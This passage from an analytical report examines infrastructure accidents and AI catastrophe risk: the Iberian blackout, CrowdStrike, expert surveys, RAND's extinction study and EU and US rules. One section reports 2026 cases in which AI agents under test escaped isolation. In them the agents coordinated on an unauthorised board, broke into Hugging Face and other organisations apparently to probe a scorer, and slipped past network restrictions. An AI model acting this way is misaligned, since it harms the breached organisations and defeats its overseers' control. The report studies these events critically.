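That morning, power had been swinging back and forth across the grid. The operators damped these oscillations, but their measures also reduced the load on the transmission lines, which tends to raise their voltage. Devices called shunt reactors could have lowered the voltage, but staff operated them by hand and had disconnected some earlier, when the voltage was low. At 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use.

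Many solar and wind plants ran in a fixed mode that didn't respond to voltage. Some conventional power stations gave less voltage support than the rules required. The operators had no live measurement of the gap between the support they needed and what they were getting, according to pv magazine.

At 12:32:57, generators supplying 355 megawatts disconnected in Granada. Each disconnection raised the voltage, which caused protection systems to disconnect other generators. Over the next 20 seconds, Spain lost another 1,655 megawatts of generation. The total was only about 8% of the 25,638 megawatts of demand that Spain eventually lost, by Digital Substation's figures. Meyer-Tien notes in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* that generators could disconnect at 435 or 440 kilovolts. The normal voltage range went up to 435 kilovolts, so the margin for error was small.

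An automatic defence plan then cut off customers in stages. This is the right response when a grid has too little generation, but it couldn't stop a collapse that began with excess voltage. Disconnecting customers reduces the load on a line, which can raise the voltage further. By 12:33:21 the alternating-current links to France and Morocco had disconnected, leaving the peninsula without power and the rest of Europe almost unaffected.

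The Iberian blackout cut power to more than 50 million people, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Portugal needed about 12 hours to restore its supply, and Spain almost 16. PISM's *Consequences of the Iberian Blackout Stretch across Europe* puts the economic losses at between €0.4 billion and more than €2 billion. Trains stopped, payment systems failed, and telecommunications traffic fell by 83%.

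The number of deaths from the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout is uncertain. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* mentions eight reported deaths. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (2025) estimates 147 more deaths than expected in Spain over three days, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 35 fewer to 330 more, so the data are compatible with no increase.

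The factors listed by the ENTSO-E panel do not include a learning system or an optimiser exploiting a bad objective. The Spanish government's inquiry ruled out a cyberattack, Enlit reported. The ENTSO-E panel did not assign legal responsibility. A year after the blackout, the Spanish regulator had opened more than 30 sanction proceedings and resolved none, according to Euro Weekly News' *Spain's 2025 blackout one year on* (2026).

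### Infrastructure accidents as an AI risk

Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, sort possible disasters by how powerful the AI is and by whose error or intention leads to them. They list "Accident in critical infrastructure" under present-day narrow AI and human error. They count only human extinction or the end of civilisation as a catastrophe, so this entry means something much worse than any blackout so far. They argue that power generation, transport and food production could once carry on without computers but increasingly can't. A wide enough failure could therefore lead to famine.

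They are more cautious about a single system. Their main example is a computer virus with some narrow AI that is good at finding weaknesses in software and writing deceptive e-mails. They think such a virus would not cause extinction if it affected only one domain. But they think a global catastrophe becomes possible if many such viruses appear at once or if one can affect almost every computer, and if somebody has programmed it to do as much damage as possible.

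The claim about a single domain seems right for cars, household devices or electricity. It fits less well with their own remark that a virus in the control systems of nuclear weapons could be a global risk without affecting many weapons. Weapons are the obvious exception because the risk depends on how much harm the equipment can do.

A failure that did not involve AI has already affected many domains at once. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, at airlines, banks and hospitals around the world. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians spent days repairing machines by hand. The update had the reach that Turchin and Denkenberger worry about, but it only stopped computers from working and did not use them to attack anything. It also affected fewer than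 1% of Windows machines.

Turchin and Denkenberger also argue that although accidents usually combine errors at several levels, most have one main contributor, and prevention should concentrate on that one. This is reasonable for the 737 MAX but not for the Iberian blackout, where the experts who examined it found several factors and recommended changes to all of them.

### General-purpose agents on real systems

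Turchin and Denkenberger imagined a virus with abilities that general-purpose language models now have. In 2026 such models broke into real organisations while working on narrow tasks.

The largest known case is an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, from 11 to 13 July. The attackers were OpenAI agents, which were taking a test of their hacking ability and were supposed to be isolated from each other and from outside systems. In an independent investigation published in August, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

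The attack breached one company's security and caused no physical damage. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI established only on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible, and then moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The agents had finished the attack a week before OpenAI knew about it. OpenAI later paused some of its training for two weeks.

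On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during security tests dating back to April. The Anadolu Agency reported that the tests were misconfigured and that malicious software from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 outside systems. The models reached real systems because of this human mistake, and they may have had no aim beyond their job of showing what they could do in a security exercise. Anthropic halted its external security evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

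The UK AI Security Institute has measured something similar in simulation. It tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the usual safeguards against hacking switched off. The Next Web reported in September that Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference could reflect a greater willingness to attack, a greater ability to succeed, or both. Because the safeguards were off, the results don't show how often the released version would behave this way.

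OpenAI strengthened its controls after July. On 20 September, an agent in a training run still got round a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped the run and paused most other work in which its most capable models could use tools.

All of these systems learned their behaviour in training, and none was narrow AI. Like Russell's climate controller, they were broadly capable and had a narrow task, but they could act only on computers.

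### What the Hugging Face agents were after

METR concluded that the agents seemed to attack mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. This fits the reward hacking in the laboratory experiments.

The agents may also have been seeking resources in general, as instrumental convergence predicts. The message board is the best evidence for this, because being able to share files and coordinate with a thousand others helps with nearly every goal. Access to another company's computers does too. METR's finding is about the main motive, so it does not rule out a secondary one.

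But Gallow distinguishes what is useful to an agent from what the agent pursues. An agent that cared only about the scorer would still gain by sharing information with the others, so the board fits either reading. Access that had nothing to do with the scoring would be stronger evidence, especially if the agents tried to keep it after they had learned what they wanted to know.

About 500 agents didn't join the attack, which is weak evidence against the claim that almost any goal would lead a capable agent to seize outside resources. It is weak because some of the 500 may never have had the opportunity, and others could have waited for the results.

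METR's reading is better supported because its investigators examined the agents' reasoning and messages as well as their actions. A model's written reasoning doesn't always show what determined its behaviour, so the investigators could still have missed something. The difference between the readings hardly matters for Hugging Face, since the agents broke in either way, but it does matter for predicting other cases. An agent preoccupied with a scorer has less reason to break into systems when there is no scorer to study, whereas an agent that seeks resources in general would have a reason in almost any job.

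### Speed, reach and recovery

| Accident | Learning or optimisation | Warning | Fast phase | What stopped or contained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 blackout | None | Nearly 2 hours | About 7 minutes | The grid broke into parts |
| Flash crash | Probably in some trading programs | Very little | 13 minutes | A five-second trading pause |
| Knight Capital | None | 1.5 hours | 45 minutes | Knight stopped sending orders |
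| 737 MAX | None | 19 weeks between the crashes | Minutes on each flight | Regulators grounded the fleet |
| Iberian blackout | None in the cascade | About 2 hours | Under 90 seconds | The links to France disconnected |
| Hugging Face attack | Yes | Not known | 3 days | OpenAI contained the agents a week later |

Most of these accidents started with a slow phase. The last phase of both blackouts was too fast for people to stop, as Wiener had feared, but Spain's voltage began to vary significantly at 10:30, two hours before the collapse, and FirstEnergy's operators had nearly two hours to discover that their alarms had failed. They had enough time but too little information, which is closer to Wiener's comparison with patients who can't feel their own limbs.

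Automatic protection helped when it matched the type of failure. The trading pause worked because it interrupted the feedback between programs, whichever one had started it. Spain's defence plan failed because its designers had prepared for a different failure, a shortage of power. Engineers can design an interlock without understanding how the controller works, but they have to anticipate the kind of danger.

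Both blackouts spread only as far as physical connections allowed, but copies of the same software can fail together without being physically connected. Every 737 MAX carried the same rule, and CrowdStrike's update reached computers on several continents within minutes. Narrow systems are therefore most likely to cause global harm if many identical ones fail together, or if they control something as destructive as nuclear weapons.

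The number of people affected is a poor measure of how close an accident came to catastrophe, because recovery depends on what the accident left intact. After the blackouts, most power stations and lines were undamaged, and in 2025 neighbouring countries could supply electricity for the restart. The largest blackout on record, in India on 31 July 2012, covered an area with more than 600 million people, but most had power again within about a day. An accident that cut power to fewer people but destroyed hundreds of large transformers could be much worse, because manufacturers can take a year or more to build a replacement.

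### Events without precedent

A long record without a catastrophe can be compatible with a substantial yearly risk. If computers have helped to run electricity grids for 60 years, and the chance of a global catastrophe from this has been the same, $p$, every year, then the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^{60}$. This stays above 5% as long as $p$ is below about 4.9%, so by the usual statistical standard the record can't rule out a yearly risk of almost one in twenty. Engineering gives good reasons to think the risk from grids is far lower, but the length of the record alone does not. The record is even less informative about human extinction, since nobody would be left to record it.

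Near misses can supply some of the missing evidence. Turchin and Denkenberger cite a night in September 1983 when a Soviet early-warning system mistakenly reported American missile launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. The system was about as narrow as a machine can be, but people responding to its warnings could have launched an arsenal capable of killing hundreds of millions. The incident is the closest real case to Wiener's push-button war. It is still hard to estimate how likely the false alarm was to start a war, because nobody knows what Petrov's superiors would have done if he had reported the warning as genuine.

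The Iberian blackout was Europe's first caused by excess voltage, so a risk estimate based on counting earlier cases would have been zero. Such a blackout was still foreseeable because engineers understood the physics, and the ENTSO-E panel says that the remedies were already technically feasible.

The record also comes mostly from machines that did not search for ways round their limits. Suppose a barrier stops all but one in 10,000 harmful commands. If a fault produces one random harmful command a year, the barrier will probably hold for thousands of years. An optimiser that could try 10,000 different harmful commands unnoticed would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through, and could then use it again. The only incidents in the record that involved systems able to search in this way occurred over a few months in 2026.

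## What researchers and official bodies think

Estimates of the risk depend heavily on judgement because the record is so short. Researchers have surveyed their colleagues about AI several times since 2016, and many respondents worry about badly chosen goals. The surveys are much less informative about narrow systems, because most of the questions concern powerful, general machines.

### Goals that are "not set right"

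AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran its third survey of AI researchers in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 people who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues, 15% of those contacted.

About half of the respondents rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. In one of these, a powerful AI system "has its goals not set right, causing a catastrophe", for example by developing and using powerful weapons. It came seventh for extreme concern, behind scenarios including false information, authoritarian control and biased decisions. Still, more than 30% of respondents thought each of the eleven deserved substantial or extreme concern. The ratings combine how likely people think a scenario is with how bad it would be, and Grace and colleagues say they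 can't separate the two.

Another set of questions began with a summary of the argument in Russell's 2014 essay *Of Myths and Moonshine* that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". This is the problem of narrow objectives. Of those asked, 54% called it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today.

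Respondents also judged how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. About 82% thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. The median respondent gave only one trait, taking actions to attain power, less than an even chance. AI researchers in 2023 therefore seem to have found harmful side effects more plausible than attempts to gain power.

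Grace and colleagues asked people for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Different people got different versions of the question, which varied in the cause or the period.

| Cause named in the question | People answering | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
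| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

These answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general, yet the people asked about it gave higher figures. The gap between the means is about 2.7 standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance, and the 2022 survey showed the same pattern. Naming a specific cause probably makes the outcome easier to imagine. Hearing about the climate controller before giving an estimate may well have the same effect.

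Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compare these figures with other surveys in the longer journal version, published in October 2025. In a 2022 forecasting study, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. In a survey the same year of 327 computational linguistics researchers, about 5% of the target group, some 36% agreed that decisions made by AI or machine-learning systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. That wording comes closest to the subject of this report, because a narrow controller also makes decisions, but nobody asked the respondents what kind of system they had in mind.

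AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, so the 2023 figures are no longer the latest. Respondents to the newer survey also answered before this year's break-ins by AI agents.

### Worries in people's own words

Some critics think that asking about extinction shapes the answers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported the objection that framing questions this way promotes the idea of AI as an existential threat. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the group wrote to every author it could contact at the chosen venues and obscured the topic in its invitation, which should have kept the survey from attracting mainly worried people. This addresses the concern about a skewed sample better than the one about leading questions.

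*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey that included the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" In the summer of 2024, the team invited almost 100,000 people who had published AI papers, and they analysed 4,260 responses. The reported response rate of 7.6% includes people who started the survey but didn't finish it.

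Malicious use came first, at 11%, followed by misuse at 10% and misinformation at 9%. Alignment and control got 4%, and existential risk 3%. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers see AI as a fairly normal technology. That may be true, but the 3% doesn't contradict the earlier surveys, because a question about people's top worry doesn't measure how many take other risks seriously. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance and considers a flood of fake news nearly certain could reasonably name the fake news.

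Some of the written answers are more useful here than the percentages. One researcher worried about how people deploy far more "stupid" AI for their own benefit, rather than about a superintelligent machine going rogue. O'Donovan and colleagues classified this as malicious use. Their separate misuse category covers incorrect or inappropriate use of AI, and would probably include a worry about putting the wrong program in charge of a dam. Misuse concerns were more than three times as common as concerns about existential risk, though most of the respondents who raised them were presumably not thinking of dams.

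### Do the sceptics know the argument?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, suggests that many sceptics have never met the arguments they reject. The survey had 111 respondents, mostly academics in machine learning, out of 1,090 contacted. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. (The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all, which is a misreading of the paper's own table.)

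Field finds two clusters of belief. One group sees AI as a controllable tool and tends to think catastrophic risks are overstated and a misbehaving system can always be turned off. The other expects advanced systems to develop drives of their own. Overall, 35% of respondents agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving system, and 51% expected self-preservation drives to emerge. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in their answers.

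Field reads this as a sign that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. Equally, worried people may go and learn the vocabulary. In a small experiment within the survey, people read one of four short passages and then rated the same statements again. Readers found Russell's 2014 essay the most convincing of the four, but their opinions hardly changed. If ignorance of the argument were the main obstacle, a clear statement of it by a famous computer scientist should have changed them more. But with only 87 people left by that stage, or about 22 per passage, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

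Almost anyone would class a grid controller as a tool rather than an agent. A researcher could hold every belief in Field's "tool" cluster and still fear such a controller, for the same reason that people fear badly designed dams. One respondent made a similar point when asked about misconceptions. The respondent doubted that neural networks would ever lead to general AI but thought it "definitely possible" to deploy AI tools where they are inappropriate, such as a neural model directly controlling a vehicle.

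None of these surveys measures opinion on narrow systems separately. Grace and colleagues' question about long-run outcomes concerns "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and Field defines artificial general intelligence as AI that surpasses the best human scientists. To learn what experts think of the energy scenario, researchers would have to ask them about a system that is excellent at balancing a grid, ignorant of everything else and connected to real switches. I would also want them to ask different experts, because whether such a system could black out a continent depends on relays, spare transformers and restart procedures, and AI researchers have no special knowledge of those.

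### Could a machine kill everyone?

People use these scenarios as literal forecasts, as models of a mechanism, and as reasons for ordinary safety engineering. Much of the argument about them is between people who have different uses in mind, and evidence against a forecast may not count against the other two uses.

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, examined whether AI could literally cause human extinction. They started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to refute it by examining nuclear war, engineered pathogens and malicious geoengineering. In each case they asked whether humans could still adapt and survive. Vermeer was not already convinced of the threat when he began, and writes in Scientific American's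 *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that pandemics and nuclear war seem more real to him than AI doom.

The team judged that even if a machine fired all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors, since people are numerous and live nearly everywhere. It thought pathogens could come closer to causing extinction, but a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave about 800,000 people, and a machine trying to cause extinction would have to kill them by other means.

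In the geoengineering case, a machine deliberately overheats the planet with gases far more potent than carbon dioxide. Sulphur hexafluoride, an insulating gas used in electrical switchgear, is one of the strongest greenhouse gases known. By a rough calculation, releasing about 450 million tonnes of it would add some 10 watts of heating per square metre, around two and a half times the effect of doubling carbon dioxide. Present emissions are about 9,000 tonnes a year. To release enough in thirty years, the machine would have to emit the gas at more than 1,600 times that rate, which would require an industry too large to overlook.

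ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* sums up Vermeer's view as extinction being possible but extremely difficult, with pandemics a bigger threat than nuclear war or climate change. The team did not prove its hypothesis and couldn't rule an AI extinction out. It identified four things that a machine would need:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems that do the killing, such as weapons or chemical plants;
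- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it is doing;
- the ability to keep itself running once nobody is left to maintain it.

Russell would dispute RAND's first condition, because the deaths in his climate scenario are only a side effect. But the condition is more reasonable than it looks. In 1750 the world had roughly 800 million people and about 280 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air, which is the controller's target. Once it had eliminated industry, it would gain almost nothing by killing farmers who burned no coal. It might still kill them to prevent them from rebuilding industry or switching it off, but only if it had a good model of people. Pursuing the target alone would cause an appalling catastrophe, but one well short of extinction.

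A narrow system meets neither the third nor the fourth condition. A carbon-accounting program, for example, can't deceive a government or maintain its own power supply. If RAND is right about what extinction requires, a narrow system can't cause it alone, but it could still contribute if people used it to cause harm. This fits the summary in The Sociable, a technology news site, that AI could do considerable damage if people programmed it to, gave it enough access to critical systems and let it make decisions.

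RAND's nuclear case concerns weapons, so it has little to do with the energy scenario, in which an optimiser takes over power stations and the likely harm is a long loss of electricity or a reactor accident. Neither would come close to causing extinction. A year without power across several continents would still be a catastrophe in the sense used here, but its likelihood can't be estimated from a study that tests only for extinction.

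Another objection is that a machine much cleverer than its designers might use a method they can't describe. I don't see how any study could answer this for a superintelligence. The objection is much weaker for a narrow controller, because engineers can list the commands it can send.

### A story as a model of a mechanism

Bostrom and Russell mostly use their stories to illustrate a general mechanism, in which a capable machine sacrifices whatever its goal leaves out. The stories can serve this purpose even if their carbon chemistry is wrong, as long as the mechanism operates in real systems. The experiments with boats, traffic and software tests show that it does, on a small scale.

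Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept that systems can misread instructions but doubt that anyone would give such a system great power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would promptly shut it down and redesign it. They argue that organisations give a system more authority only after it has behaved acceptably with less, so one without common sense would fail long before it was given control of anything important.

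This account improves on Pinker's appeal to a culture of safety because it explains why people would never deploy the dangerous machine. Google's cooling system, which made recommendations for two years before it controlled anything, fits the account well.

The 737 MAX fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument badly, since Boeing gave the flight software more power during development and still put it into service with a basic flaw. In the traffic simulations, the good behaviour of small agents didn't carry over to larger ones. This year's AI agents got into other companies' computers through misconfigured tests and weak isolation, so nobody granted them that access, in steps or otherwise. I think Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the paperclip machine but too confident about the cases between it and the robot in the shop.

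Dan Hendrycks and two colleagues at the Center for AI Safety give the mechanism less prominence than Russell does. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* sorts the dangers into malicious use, competitive races, organisational failures and rogue AIs. Optimising a faulty proxy is one of several problems in the last group, alongside drifting goals, power-seeking and deception. A narrow controller that floods a valley would belong mainly with the organisational failures, next to Chernobyl and the Challenger space shuttle, where the remedies are familiar, such as several independent layers of defence. The categories overlap, so a utility that cut testing short to keep up with a rival, and then deployed a controller with a faulty proxy, would have three of the four problems.

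Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helps to lead the Future of Life Institute, sees narrowness as part of the solution. In his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He wants governments to prevent this combination, partly through limits on computing power and strict legal liability, and to encourage powerful tools that lack at least one of the three. A protein-folding program, for example, is highly intelligent but neither general nor autonomous. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* makes a related proposal for a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it, though its knowledge would be broad.

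Aguirre's proposal would exclude Russell's controller, which has all three of his properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. It would leave most grid controllers alone, which is right if the danger is a machine escaping human control. But the three properties don't include how much a system controls. A simple autonomous program connected to a whole country's substations can do enormous damage even with little generality or intelligence. Replacing general agents with narrow tools would reduce the risk of a takeover but not the risk from badly connected tools, which needs its own rules.

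### What official bodies require

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, covers general-purpose AI and does not cover single-purpose systems such as climate controllers. It examines malicious use, malfunctions and wider social effects, and treats loss of control as one kind of malfunction.

National risk assessments cover more hazards in less detail. RAND (2024) assessed six threats for the US Department of Homeland Security: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, rapid climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. Treating AI as a separate hazard suits emergency planners but fits narrow AI poorly, because a system that disrupted the grid or mismanaged a climate intervention would do harm through other hazards on the list, or through infrastructure that isn't on it.

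The European Union's AI Act comes closest to regulating the kinds of systems in these scenarios. As adopted in 2024, it classes an AI system as high-risk if it is meant to be a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, keep logs, test for accuracy and robustness, and design the system so that a person can override or stop it. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month. They now start on 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

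The Act is unclear about which controllers the category covers. Its definition of a safety component includes any component whose failure endangers people or property, which would seem to cover a program that sets the output of power stations. But the explanatory text describes safety components in infrastructure as things that protect it without being necessary for it to function, such as systems that monitor water pressure. A program that runs the grid is necessary for the grid to function, so on that reading it would face looser rules than a program that only protects the grid.

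The Act can exempt a system on the high-risk list from the duties if it performs only a "narrow procedural task" and poses no significant risk, so European law counts narrowness in a system's favour. The Act also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, which would probably include the alarm program in Ohio, Knight Capital's order router and Boeing's flight software. Grid codes, market rules and aviation law apply to such software instead.

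American guidance for infrastructure operators is voluntary and practical. In its April 2024 guidelines, the Department of Homeland Security tells operators to prepare for attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in the design or use of AI. The last category includes an optimiser with a bad objective, although the department doesn't describe it in those terms. In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several other countries published principles for using AI in operational technology, the equipment that runs physical processes. The agencies advise operators to ask first whether AI is the right tool, to send data out of the control network without opening a way back in, to keep a person responsible for decisions, and to make sure the plant can return to manual or conventional control.

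An engineer who had never heard of Wiener or Russell could have written nearly all of this, which supports the third use of the scenarios. People who find the climate controller scenario absurd and people who find it terrifying can agree that the system needs a breaker the software can't close, without settling what a superintelligence would want.

The agencies are much warier of language models than of older kinds of machine learning. Their guidance says that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in operational technology, because their output is unpredictable and hard to explain. A utility that connected a general-purpose agent to its control room would have a system with both broad abilities and wide reach. In Europe, the utility could face both the rules for general-purpose models and, from December 2027, those for critical infrastructure. In the United States,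 no general federal AI law would prevent the connection, and the strongest constraints would be the existing reliability and nuclear safety rules.
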